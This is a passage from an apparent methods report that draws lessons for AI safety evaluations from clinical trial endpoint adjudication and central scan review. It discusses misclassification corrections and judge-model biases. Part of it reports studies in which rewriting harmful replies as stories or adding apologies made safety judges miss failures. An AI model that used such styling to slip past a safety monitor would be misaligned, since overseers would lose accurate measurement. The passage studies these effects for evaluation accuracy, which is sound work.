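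Godolphin and colleagues conclude that adjudication is important when outcome assessors are not blinded and may be unnecessary in large blinded trials. Their differential simulation shows the effect bias could have but doesn't measure how often bias occurs. Three of the five trials had blinded assessors, and their 2022 review found no stroke trial whose result would have changed without adjudication. But they also cite research by Hróbjartsson and colleagues in which unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 36% on average when the outcome was a subjective yes-or-no judgement. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe is usually a subjective yes-or-no judgement too.

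### A sound comparison can hide wrong absolute rates

In the trial with 5,000 patients, losing 649 events leaves the relative risk at 0.82 but cuts the event rate from 20% to 7%. A committee that found every missing event would nearly triple the event rate without changing the effect estimate. So site investigators may have miscounted events even when a trial gets the same effect estimate with and without its committee, as most do.

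Many trials can tolerate that because their main purpose is to compare treatments, but safety evaluations often publish the absolute rates, as Yang and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues say that evaluations commonly report the raw share of responses that a judge model marks correct. They warn that some apparent advances may come from differences between evaluation procedures, since each has its own errors.

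If the error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the model with an observed rate of 12.5%, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on disease screening. Evaluators can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having experts label a sample of replies that the first-pass raters or judge model have also labelled. Experts could therefore make the reported failure rate more accurate without ruling on every contested case, if the sample also includes uncontested replies.

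The correction divides by J, which magnifies any uncertainty, so it needs a large expert-labelled sample when the raters are poor. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a J of 0.6, narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points took about 200 expert-labelled cases, even with an unlimited test set. The correction also treats the experts' labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people do not disagree or that a fixed protocol has settled their disagreements. If that protocol is to defer to one senior reviewer with an unusual standard, the corrected rate will reflect that standard.

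An observed failure rate of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions, and that reported no failures in one batch. If there are no false alarms, the correction divides zero by 0.2, which is still zero. The paper concludes that a reported 0% cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels. That is too strong if the judge's sensitivity to individual failures is known, because enough cases with no flags would then rule out a high rate. But the paper measured sensitivity only by pattern, and a judge that never recognises a particular kind of failure could report zero however often that kind occurs.

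Differential error makes the correction even riskier, so it is better to prevent differential error than to correct it afterwards. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores, the estimate for Gemma 3 went from 12.7 points behind to 33 behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but with a confidence interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. A different method, which starts from expert labels for each model and adjusts them using the judge's labels, got the direction right but put the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

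### Hiding which model wrote the reply

The simplest way to prevent this bias is to remove the model's name before the first-pass raters see the reply. The raters in the invented example could not favour the new model if they did not know which replies came from it. Adjudication by blinded experts can serve the same purpose, but hiding the name takes much less work and protects every label, including those an adjudicator would never see.

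Judge models can score a text very differently depending on which model is named as its author. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested this by putting true and false names on texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Claude's overall score fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% under Gemini's.

Even a label that names no model can shift scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose story elements from a fixed list, so that there was no writing style to recognise, and then to score one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Judges gave about 0.4 points more to a selection labelled as their own than to one labelled as another model's, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference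 for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

Real replies have a style that remains when the model's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' clinical questions and then rank all eight answers. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. On 200 questions, models placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when names were shown. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias, which Ansari and colleagues think is more likely to come from style, formatting or habits of reasoning than from the names.

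These habits are distinctive enough to identify a model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that attributed replies to the right one of five chat models 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For a group of four open models, accuracy was still 93.0% when replies were limited to one short paragraph and 91.4% when they had to be in plain text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, without special training, could name the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though accuracy was at most 35% for other companies' models. Those texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, not chatbot replies. Neither study tested human raters, but someone who reads hundreds of replies a week might well learn to recognise a model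 too.

Style can also cause differential error even when the rater doesn't know who wrote the reply. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave judge models two copies of the same reply, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. In a comparison between two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies moved GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 percentage points in that model's favour. Current judges may do better, since the 11 tested date from 2023 and 2024 and one of them, Command R Plus, was barely affected.

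*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured the effect of style on error rates directly. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. Human annotators gave the rewritten replies the same labels as before. But one safety judge, built for the HarmBench test set, missed 36% of the harmful replies after the rewrite, up from 12%, and its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. If two models both truly fail 10% of the time, but one writes plainly and the other in stories, the formula gives measured failure rates of 28.6% and 19.0%, so the second model's failure rate appears a third lower.

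An adjudicator who reads the same reply may also be swayed by its style. To check for such effects, Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and reporting the difference in J between models, with a confidence interval. Comparing two models this way requires paying experts to label a sample of replies from each.

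## What endpoint committees changed in heart and stroke trials

In heart and stroke trials, labels from site investigators and endpoint committees usually give almost the same estimate of the treatment effect, even when the committee rejected a quarter or more of the events the sites reported. It is harder to say whether the committees were right to reject those events, but a few trials provide some evidence.

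### How far committees moved the effect estimate

Cochrane's reviewers looked for trials in which site investigators and a committee had both labelled the same yes-or-no outcome. For each set of labels, they took the odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the site investigators' odds ratio by the committee's. A trial with an odds ratio of 0.76 from the site investigators and 0.80 from the committee would have a ratio of 0.95. A ratio below 1 means the site investigators' labels made the new treatment look better than the committee's labels did.

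Across 47 trials with 275,078 patients, the combined ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). The review covered only outcomes that required some judgement, so unmistakable events do not explain this result.

Analyses of narrower groups of trials gave similar results. Pogue, Walter and Yusuf (2009), in *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes*, pooled ten cardiovascular trials that one research institute ran, with 95,038 participants and more than 9,000 events. They also found a ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02). Godolphin and colleagues report a ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) for 14 trials that counted strokes, alone or together with other events. Their fifteenth trial measured disability, and its odds ratio was 0.50 on the site investigators' scores and 0.57 on the committee's.

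The three analyses are not independent, because Cochrane's reviewers included trials from earlier meta-analyses and probably counted some of the same ones. They also cover only trials that kept and shared both sets of labels. Godolphin and colleagues identified 74 more stroke trials that might have qualified but could not get the results they needed. They describe the trials they included as mostly high-quality, with objective outcomes. Badly run trials, in which a committee might have more to correct, are less likely to appear in these averages.

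An average of 1.00 could also occur if committees moved results in opposite directions in different trials. Statistical tests found no sign of this, but they may not be sensitive enough. For the 14 stroke trials, the test for differences between trials gave P = 1.00, which means their ratios varied less than chance would predict. This is probably because both estimates in a trial come from largely the same events. A test that does not account for this overlap overestimates random variation and could fail to detect a trial in which the committee made a real difference.

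### Trials in which investigators knew the treatment

If knowing the treatment biases site investigators, a committee should matter most in unblinded trials. Cochrane's reviewers divided their trials by whether the site investigators were blinded and, for the unblinded trials, by how events reached the committee:

| Site investigators | Events the committee judged | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
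|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded | Those the site investigators reported | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Unblinded | Those found independently of the site investigators | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

The ratio of 0.76 comes from only two trials, and its interval includes 1. In those trials, the new treatment looked considerably better on the site investigators' labels than on the committee's, which is consistent with the bias that supporters of adjudication fear. In the other ten unblinded trials, the new treatment looked slightly worse on the site investigators' labels.

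It is also unclear whether the three groups really differ. The review's abstract gives P = 0.03 for the difference, but Godolphin and colleagues cite the same review with P = 0.07, and a standard chi-squared test on the published ratios and intervals gives about 0.16. The reviewers may have used another method or more detailed data, but such varied P values only weakly support their suggestion that committees might matter most in unblinded trials.

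The other reviews found no such pattern. Site investigators knew which treatment patients received in six of the 15 stroke trials, and Godolphin and colleagues saw no link between blinding and the committee's influence. Pogue and colleagues got the same results for blinded and unblinded trials, though few were unblinded. The case for a committee in unblinded trials therefore depends more on simulations and studies comparing blinded with unblinded assessors than on trials in which a committee visibly removed a bias.

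### Hospitalisations that committees rejected

The seven heart failure and diabetes trials that Wandel and colleagues analysed were all double-blind. Committees confirmed 87.9% to 99.2% of the cardiovascular deaths that sites reported, but only 61.6% to 88.0% of the heart failure hospitalisations. The highest rate came from a trial that enrolled patients already in hospital with acute heart failure, and the lowest from a trial in people with diabetes.

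Many rejections were to be expected, because trial organisers encourage investigators to report anything that might be an event, and breathlessness or swelling can have other causes. Sites also have to supply enough evidence. In PARAGON-HF, one of the seven trials, about 92% of rejections were attributed to documents that did not establish the required signs, symptoms and treatment. The committee therefore often rejected a report because the file could not prove heart failure, rather than because it had found another diagnosis.

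Wandel and colleagues then checked the labels against a later outcome, death from any cause. They counted each patient as not hospitalised until the first reported heart failure hospitalisation, then moved the patient to the confirmed or the rejected group. Otherwise, the time patients survived before hospitalisation would have counted towards the hospitalised groups and made their death rates look too low.

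| Trial | Patients | Reported hospitalisations confirmed | Died after a confirmed one | Died after a rejected one | Died with none reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | Chronic heart failure | 68.0% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 14.2% |
| ATMOSPHERE | Chronic heart failure | 62.2% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 20.4% |
| PARAGON-HF | Chronic heart failure | 69.2% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| ASTRONAUT | Acute heart failure | 80.0% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
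| RELAX-AHF-2 | Acute heart failure | 88.0% | 18.6% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| ALTITUDE | Diabetes | 61.6% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 9.5% |
| NAVIGATOR | Pre-diabetes | 72.9% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 6.0% |

In PARADIGM-HF, whether the committee confirmed or rejected a reported hospitalisation barely predicted whether the patient would die. After adjustment for age, kidney function and other risks, patients with a confirmed hospitalisation died at 5.8 times the rate of patients with none reported, and patients with a rejected one died at 5.7 times that rate. ASTRONAUT is the only trial with a large gap between the confirmed and rejected groups, but its rejected group was small, with 18 deaths among 95 patients.

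The rejected hospitalisations were not trivial, but the death rates do not show that they were for heart failure. Someone with a weak heart who goes into hospital with pneumonia is also more likely to die than someone who stays at home, and Wandel and colleagues acknowledge that any hospitalisation may signal higher risk. It would be fairer to compare these patients with those hospitalised for a reason that nobody reported as heart failure, but the group with no reported heart failure hospitalisation also includes people who never went into hospital.

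EMPEROR-Preserved, a more recent trial of the drug empagliflozin, has the same ambiguity. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Centrally Adjudicated Heart Failure Outcomes* (Carson, Teerlink and colleagues, 2025) found that patients' later risk of death was similar whether the committee confirmed a reported heart failure hospitalisation or gave it a different cause. Perhaps the site investigators were right about the cause, or perhaps other serious causes carry a similar risk of death.

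The same problem would arise if a developer checked safety labels against what later happened to real users. Suppose users later came to harm equally often whether an expert had marked their conversations safe or unsafe. The expert might have missed real failures by the model, but both groups might also consist of people who were already in serious danger, whatever the model said to them.

The rejections made estimates for heart failure hospitalisation less precise. The variance was typically 23.6% lower with the site investigators' labels, because there were more events to count. A trial using the committee's labels would need roughly 31% more events to be as precise. For cardiovascular death, however, the variance was 11.2% higher with the site investigators' labels.

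The committee's effect estimates were close to the site investigators' in most of the trials. Across trials, the two sets of hazard ratios correlated well for cardiovascular death, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect fit). For heart failure hospitalisation alone, R² was only 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.83. Seven trials are too few to say how closely the two sets of estimates usually match on that outcome. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed seven of the 16 researchers, so, like Roche, it has a financial interest in less review.

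### Rejected events that the treatment seemed to prevent

A treatment's effect on the events a committee rejected can be better evidence than later deaths of whether some of those events were real. If a drug prevents only one kind of event, and the people reporting events do not know who is taking it, the drug should reduce the number of rejected events only if some of them were of that kind.

SHARP, the trial that made this comparison possible, gave 9,270 people with chronic kidney disease either a placebo or a combination of two cholesterol-lowering drugs and followed them for a median of 4.9 years. The main outcome was major atherosclerotic events, which included heart attacks, most strokes and operations to reopen blocked arteries. Trained staff, usually nurses, interviewed patients every six months and recorded what they reported, and no local doctor reviewed these reports. Kidney specialists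 who did not know which treatment each patient had received then compared the reports with hospital documents.

Herrington, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials*, found that these specialists had rejected 324 of 1,275 reported atherosclerotic events, or 25%. They had also reviewed 3,538 other reports that might conceal such an event, and found 194 more. The effect estimates were:

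| Events counted | Number | Rate ratio, drug against placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All reported events, before adjudication | 1,275 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) |
| Final events, after adjudication | 1,145 | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.94) |
| Rejected events only | 324 | 0.80 (0.65 to 1.00) |
| Events found during adjudication only | 194 | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.35) |

The drugs appear to have reduced the rejected events about as much as the final ones. Herrington and colleagues conclude that many of the rejected events were probably real atherosclerotic disease that failed to meet strict criteria. The drugs had no apparent effect on the events that the specialists added. Adjudication may therefore have removed some informative events and added less informative ones, although the intervals are wide and the change from 0.80 to 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

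Developers could try a similar test on a safety evaluation. They could train a model specifically to ask about suicidal intent, then check whether blinded raters flag fewer replies for failing to ask than they did before the training. If the flags an expert rejects fall as sharply as those the expert upholds, the expert has probably been rejecting some real failures. The test would work only if the training did not change the model's style in ways that influenced the raters.

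SHARP also shows how much the need for adjudication depends on the outcome. The specialists rejected only 28 of 2,115 reports that a patient had started long-term dialysis or received a kidney transplant, but rejected 38% of reported non-fatal heart attacks and 56% of reported deaths from coronary heart disease. Patients and nurses rarely mistake a transplant for something else, but a cause of death often has to be inferred from incomplete records.

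### Similar estimates with different consequences

In EMPEROR-Preserved, the committee confirmed 67.4% of the events that site investigators reported for the main outcome, which was cardiovascular death or hospitalisation for heart failure. The hazard ratio was 0.77 with the investigators' reports and 0.79 with the committee's labels. But the trial was designed to run until it reached a set number of events, and Carson and colleagues calculate that it would have done so six months earlier with the investigators' reports.

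COMPASS shows that even a tiny change can alter a trial's conclusion. The trial assigned 27,395 people with stable artery disease to aspirin, the anti-clotting drug rivaroxaban, or both. Site investigators and the committee, all blinded, agreed almost perfectly on the main outcome (kappa 0.94), which combined cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack. Gaba, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Comparison of Investigator-Reported vs Centrally Adjudicated Major Adverse Cardiac Events* (2022), compared the results:

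| Comparison with aspirin alone | Site investigators' labels | Committee's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban plus aspirin | 0.75 (0.66 to 0.85), P < 0.001 | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.86), P < 0.001 |
| Rivaroxaban alone | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99), P = 0.04 | 0.90 (0.79 to 1.03), P = 0.12 |

The hazard ratio for rivaroxaban alone moved by only 0.02, but the result was statistically significant only with the investigators' labels. Gaba and colleagues conclude that investigators' reports may be a more efficient alternative to adjudication in blinded trials. That conclusion fits the results for the combined treatment well. For rivaroxaban alone, dropping the committee would have turned a negative finding into a positive one, and we can't tell from the comparison which was correct.

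Other trials have had larger disputes over what their committees did. PARAGON-HF narrowly missed statistical significance with its committee's labels but reached it with the investigators' labels. In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) re-examined PLATO, a trial of the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor, because of a suspected imbalance between site and central diagnoses.

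The lesson from COMPASS applies to any evaluation with a pass mark. If a company releases a new model only when it is significantly safer than the old one, a few relabelled replies could decide the release even if the measured difference barely changed. Reporting the difference and its interval under both sets of labels would show readers how close the decision was.

### GLASSY and the events that sites missed

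The main evidence on the other side is GLASSY, in which Leonardi and colleagues added a committee to part of an unblinded trial. The committee covered 7,585 of the trial's 15,991 patients and confirmed 88% of the reported events that it could judge. It also confirmed 377 events that the investigators had not reported, which made up 18% of the final total. More than two-thirds of these unreported events were bleeds.

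Adjudication raised the number of events in GLASSY by about 7%, whereas it lowered most event counts in COMPASS by 10% to 15%. The search for unreported events gave GLASSY's committee more chances to add events.

Agreement in GLASSY was also much lower than in COMPASS. It was 0.71 for bleeding, 0.59 for stroke, 0.54 for heart attack and 0.39 for a clot in a stent, on a variant of kappa that works better when one label is much more common than the other. Agreement was lower partly because Leonardi and colleagues calculated it only among suspected events. The investigators and the committee disagreed on 33 of the 112 suspected strokes compared. Even if those 33 were all in different patients, they would account for only 0.4% of the people in GLASSY. Raters in an AI safety evaluation can likewise look more reliable when agreement is calculated on every reply instead of only on flagged ones.

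Despite the disagreements, the treatment effects were generally in the same direction with both sets of labels, and Leonardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects. For rare outcomes such as stroke, however, the test was based on few events. GLASSY is strong evidence that site investigators can miss events, but it does not show that a committee would have changed the trial's conclusion.

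GLASSY also differs from most of these trials because no committee was planned when its investigators joined. Like Lian and colleagues, Godolphin and colleagues suspect that site investigators take more care when they know someone will check their labels, which they call a "policing effect". If so, comparing labels before and after adjudication understates a committee's value. This effect could explain GLASSY's lower agreement, but so could its lack of blinding and its way of counting. A safety evaluation might get some of the same benefit cheaply by telling raters that an expert will review a random sample of their labels.

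### Agreement depends on what the label describes

Site investigators and committees agreed about 90% of the time on strokes, or on combined outcomes that included stroke, in the three large trials for which Godolphin and colleagues give figures. The hazard ratios hardly moved:

| Trial | Agreement | Site investigators' hazard ratio | Committee's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | 90% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
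| SOCRATES | 91% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| POINT | 91% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, which analysed POINT, limits its conclusion to studies with well-controlled blinding and trained investigators. Even in POINT, the hazard ratio for major bleeding, a rarer outcome, changed more, from 2.58 with the investigators' labels to 2.32 with the committee's.

Scoring a patient's disability requires more interpretation than recording a stroke, and local and central assessors disagree more often about it. In a trial across nine European countries, they gave different scores to 25.8% of patients, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025). In two earlier single-country trials, the figures were 10.6% and 13.2%. None of the three drugs in the European trial had a clear effect with either set of scores, although the odds ratio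 for metoclopramide moved from 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) to 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14).

Some of this disagreement comes from what the adjudicator can see. In REVASCAT, the stroke trial that measured disability, central adjudicators matched the local score 63% of the time when they had a phone recording and 87% when they had a video.

Agreement was lowest on whether a treatment had caused a patient's serious adverse event. In ENOS, a trial of blood pressure treatment after stroke, investigators and adjudicators chose from five answers ranging from "definitely" to "definitely not", and they gave the same answer only 54% of the time. Having five answers lowers raw agreement, but even the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.31. Yet the two groups counted almost the same number of patients with a serious adverse event, 1,031 and 1,022.

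Judging a conversation often involves the same kind of reasoning about causes. To decide whether a chatbot's reply put a suicidal user at greater risk, a rater has to imagine what the user would have done after a different reply. The trials provide little evidence that errors in such judgements cancel out. Godolphin and colleagues report similar effect estimates in ENOS for all serious adverse events, but they give no such comparison for the events that investigators or adjudicators attributed to the treatment. Most of the evidence that adjudication changes little comes from outcomes such as strokes, on which doctors already agree fairly well.

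### What each changed label cost

Godolphin and colleagues also estimated what adjudication cost in nine stroke trials, using questionnaires that the trial teams completed afterwards. The totals ranged from £2,733 to £135,627, and two trials spent more than £100,000. The mean cost per outcome that adjudication changed was £2,295 (standard deviation £1,482). They call the changed outcomes "corrected", which assumes that the committee was right each time, and they warn that the costs are approximate.

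An AI developer usually has the full conversation and has no hospital records to collect and redact, so each expert review should cost far less than in a trial. But the cost of each changed label also depends on how often the expert disagrees with the first-pass raters. If an expert charges £20 to review a reply and changes one label in ten, each change costs £200 on average, and some of those changes may be wrong.

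## What central review of scans changed in cancer trials

Cancer trials are a harder test of adjudication than most heart and stroke trials because their main outcome often depends on how someone reads a scan, and the doctor who reads it first often knows which treatment the patient is receiving. On average, local doctors' readings and blinded independent central review produce similar estimates of the treatment effect. Local readings slightly favour the new treatment in open-label trials, where the treatment isn't hidden, and they can differ much more from central review when a trial reports only one group's response rate.

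### Two outcomes that depend on reading scans

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time from joining the trial until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Others measure the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink enough to count as a partial or complete response. For solid tumours, both usually rely on the Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours (RECIST), a set of rules for reading scans. The reader picks some tumours as "target lesions" at the start and measures them again on each later scan. A 20% increase in their diameter, marked growth elsewhere or a new tumour counts as progression.

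These rules leave the person reading the scan to decide which tumours to measure, where each one ends and whether a spot is new. Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE*, describe disagreements over such decisions in INTEGRATE, a trial of the drug regorafenib for cancers of the stomach and oesophagus. When new fluid appeared in one patient's abdomen, one central radiologist counted it as progression and another did not. For two other patients, the local doctor recorded a new tumour that the central reviewers thought had been there from the start.

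Local and central readers often disagree. *Main factors associated with variability in the assessment of the objective response* (Daniele, Giovagnoli and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the breast cancer trial PHEREXA patient by patient. Local and central readers disagreed about the best response achieved by 116 of 364 patients (32%), and kappa was 0.48. The odds of disagreement rose by about 20% with each additional target lesion, perhaps because readers had more chances to choose different lesions or measure them differently.

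Many trials cannot hide the treatment from the doctor who makes these judgements. An infusion is hard to disguise as a pill, and surgery is even harder to disguise. Even in INTEGRATE, which was double-blind, the researchers worried that doctors would recognise regorafenib by the rash it can cause. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) found that 132 of 237 large trials with a progression outcome (56%) were open-label. Central review provided the main result in 111 of the 237. Another 45 trials used it to check the main result. The two analyses led to the same conclusion in 35 of those and to different conclusions in one, and the other nine trials did not clearly report the result of the check.

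### A small average gap with large exceptions

Lian and colleagues compared local and central readings across Roche's trials, which had more than 32,000 patients. The 46 trials with progression results gave 55 comparisons, because some tested several treatments. The local and central hazard ratios were closely correlated (0.946 on a logarithmic scale). Lian and colleagues then divided each central hazard ratio by the local one, so a result above 1 means the local readings made the new treatment look better. The average was 1.044 overall, 1.062 in open-label comparisons and 1.014 in double-blind ones. The open-label and double-blind intervals overlap, so the difference between the two averages may be due to chance.

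The gaps in some individual trials were much larger than the averages. In 17 of the 55 comparisons (31%), the central hazard ratio was more than 15% higher than the local one, meaning a weaker treatment effect. A gap of that size would turn a local hazard ratio of 0.70 into one above 0.80. These comparisons tended to be small, with a median of 351 patients, and small trials give noisier estimates. But noise alone should produce large gaps in both directions about equally often. The split was roughly even in the double-blind comparisons, where central review made the effect at least 15% weaker in three and at least 15% stronger in two. In the open-label comparisons, it was 14 to one. That imbalance is better evidence of bias than the average of 1.062.

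Forty-six comparisons had a formal test of statistical significance, and the local and central readings led to the same conclusion in 40. But neither reading was significant in 23 of those 40, which leaves 17 where both were. In five of the other six comparisons, only the local reading was significant. So of the 22 treatments that succeeded on the local readings, five (23%) would have failed on central review. Roche submitted two of those five for approval, and regulators accepted them on the local readings, which were the trials' main results.

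Researchers outside Roche have found a similar average. Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, combined 92 published results for solid tumours. On average, the local hazard ratio was 0.95 times the central one (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.98), which means the local readings were more favourable to the drugs being tested. For response rates, the local and central odds ratios were the same on average (ratio 1.00, 0.91 to 1.09).

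Only 92 (62%) of the 149 reports that could have given both progression results did so. Funada and colleagues wrote to 121 researchers for missing details, and one supplied enough to use. If trial teams tend to leave out a second reading that contradicts the first, the published average makes the two readings look closer than they are. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by including every eligible Roche trial whatever its result, and their open-label average was almost the same. A large unreported gap between the readings therefore seems unlikely, at least for trials run to one big company's standards.

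Two newer meta-analyses looked at particular kinds of cancer. One of them, *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)* (Tang, Dang and colleagues, 2025), studied blood cancers, where doctors often rely on laboratory tests as well as scans. The investigators' and central reviewers' readings led to the same statistical conclusion in all 33 comparisons that were formally tested. Tang and colleagues, some of whom work for Pfizer, conclude that central review adds little in this field. But their average gap between the two readings was about as large as the one Funada and colleagues found. It was not statistically significant, though they had fewer than half as many comparisons.

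Eljilany, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, pooled 12 trials with 4,915 patients and found a somewhat larger gap. They illustrate the average gap with a treatment that delays progression from 10 months to 14.3 months on the local readings and 13.2 months on the central ones. The two readings led to different conclusions in one trial.

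The table puts all these ratios the same way round, so that a figure above 1 means the local readings were more favourable to the new treatment:

| Trials | Number | Central hazard ratio divided by local (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, open-label | 38 comparisons | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) |
| Roche, double-blind | 17 comparisons | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07) |
| Solid tumours, open-label (Funada and colleagues) | 92 results | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.10) |
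| Blood cancers (Tang and colleagues) | 35 comparisons | 1.04 (0.97 to 1.12) |
| Melanoma (Eljilany and colleagues) | 12 trials | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) |

These gaps are slightly larger than the average of 1.00 that Cochrane's reviewers found across all areas of medicine, and they are consistently in the direction that supporters of adjudication would predict. But favouritism may not explain all of them. Among the melanoma trials, the gap was larger in double-blind trials (a median of 1.16) than in open-label ones (1.00), the opposite of what favouritism would produce. With so few trials, one or two unusual ones could explain this difference. Eljilany and colleagues also warn that local and central analyses can follow different rules about when to confirm progression and when to stop counting a patient, which can move the ratio away from 1 even if nobody is biased.

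### When there is no second group to compare

Many cancer drugs first reach patients based on an uncontrolled trial, in which everyone gets the new drug and the result is one group's response rate. Because there is no second group, errors in reading the scans can't cancel out in a comparison.

*Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates Compared to Blinded Independent Central* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) compared local and central response rates in 17 mid-stage trials, nearly all without a control treatment. The local rate averaged 1.24 times the central rate (1.005 to 1.478). At that ratio, a drug with a central response rate of 30% would have a local rate of about 37%. Progression-free survival in the same trials hardly differed between the two readings. Dello Russo and Navarra suggest that response is harder to judge because it depends on fewer scans and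 on telling a partial response from a tumour that has stopped growing.

The figure of 1.24 probably overstates the usual gap. It is a simple average over 31 groups of patients, so a group of 16 counts as much as one of 300. In one group of 97 people with kidney cancer, local doctors counted 21 responses and central reviewers counted five. Without that group, the average falls to 1.14. The median of all 31 ratios is 1.09.

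Zettler (2025), in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, makes the same criticism of the unweighted average but reports a different result. Zettler compared 31 pairs of local and central response rates from the 20 uncontrolled trials behind a set of recent FDA approvals for solid tumours. The local rate was higher in 15 pairs and the central rate in 14, and the combined odds ratio was 0.98 (0.87 to 1.11). Tang and colleagues also found almost no gap in 29 uncontrolled trials of blood cancer treatments.

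Zettler acknowledges that the sample has a weakness too, because it includes only trials that succeeded. In 17 of the 20, the central rate was the main outcome, so a trial in which central reviewers rejected many of the responses that local doctors had recorded was less likely to lead to an approval and enter the sample. Zettler gives the example of KEYNOTE-695, a trial of a combination treatment for melanoma, which failed in this way. It needed a response rate of at least 17%, and the local rate was 18.8% but the central rate was 10.2%.

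Randomised trials show how local readings affect both response rates and the comparison between treatments. In the blood cancer trials with two groups, the odds of a response were 1.23 times as high on local readings as on central ones in the group receiving the new treatment, and 1.30 times as high in the control group. Because these differences were similar, the treatment's effect on response was nearly the same on both readings (a ratio of 0.99). Dello Russo and Navarra found the same pattern in 21 large trials, most of them in solid tumours. Local response rates were about 20% higher than central ones across the treatment and control groups, but the odds ratios comparing treatments were similar on both readings in the four trials that reported them.

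The errors do not always cancel out between treatment groups. In the patient-level analysis of PHEREXA, the local response rate was 1.9 points above the central one among patients on standard treatment, but 8.7 points above it among those who also received the trial drug, pertuzumab. The drug's apparent benefit was therefore 12.6 points on the local readings and 5.8 on the central ones. An earlier analysis of the trial's summary figures had found that local rates were about four points higher in both groups, so the imbalance may depend on which patients and scans the researchers counted. Daniele and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled trials need both local and central readings.

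Publishing a failure rate for a single model is much like running a drug trial without a control group. Lenient raters make a drug's response rate too high and a model's failure rate too low. If a model's true failure rate is 5% and the raters miss one failure in five and flag no false ones, they report 4%, and the model passes a release limit of 4.5%. Expert review of the labels matters more in this case than in a comparison of two models, particularly when the result is close to the limit.

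### How central review can add its own bias

When local and central results differ, either could be wrong. Informative censoring can distort the central results, because a patient's scans often stop once the local doctor declares progression.

In *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, the statistician Dodd illustrates the problem with a patient scanned every six weeks. If the central reader sees progression at week 12 and the local doctor sees it only at week 18, the central analysis records the earlier date. If the local doctor declares progression at week 12 and the central reader disagrees, there may be no scan at week 18 to show who was right. The central analysis then censors the patient at week 12, meaning it stops counting her from that point. Central review can therefore date progression earlier than the local doctor did, but rarely later.

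Standard survival methods assume that censored patients would have fared like those who stayed under observation, but patients whose doctors had just declared progression probably fare worse. An invented group of 100 patients shows what it can do:

1. At week 12, local doctors declare progression in 40 patients, and their scans stop.
2. Central reviewers agree about 25 of the 40. They censor the other 15.
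3. At week 18, everyone agrees that 12 of the remaining 60 patients have progressed.

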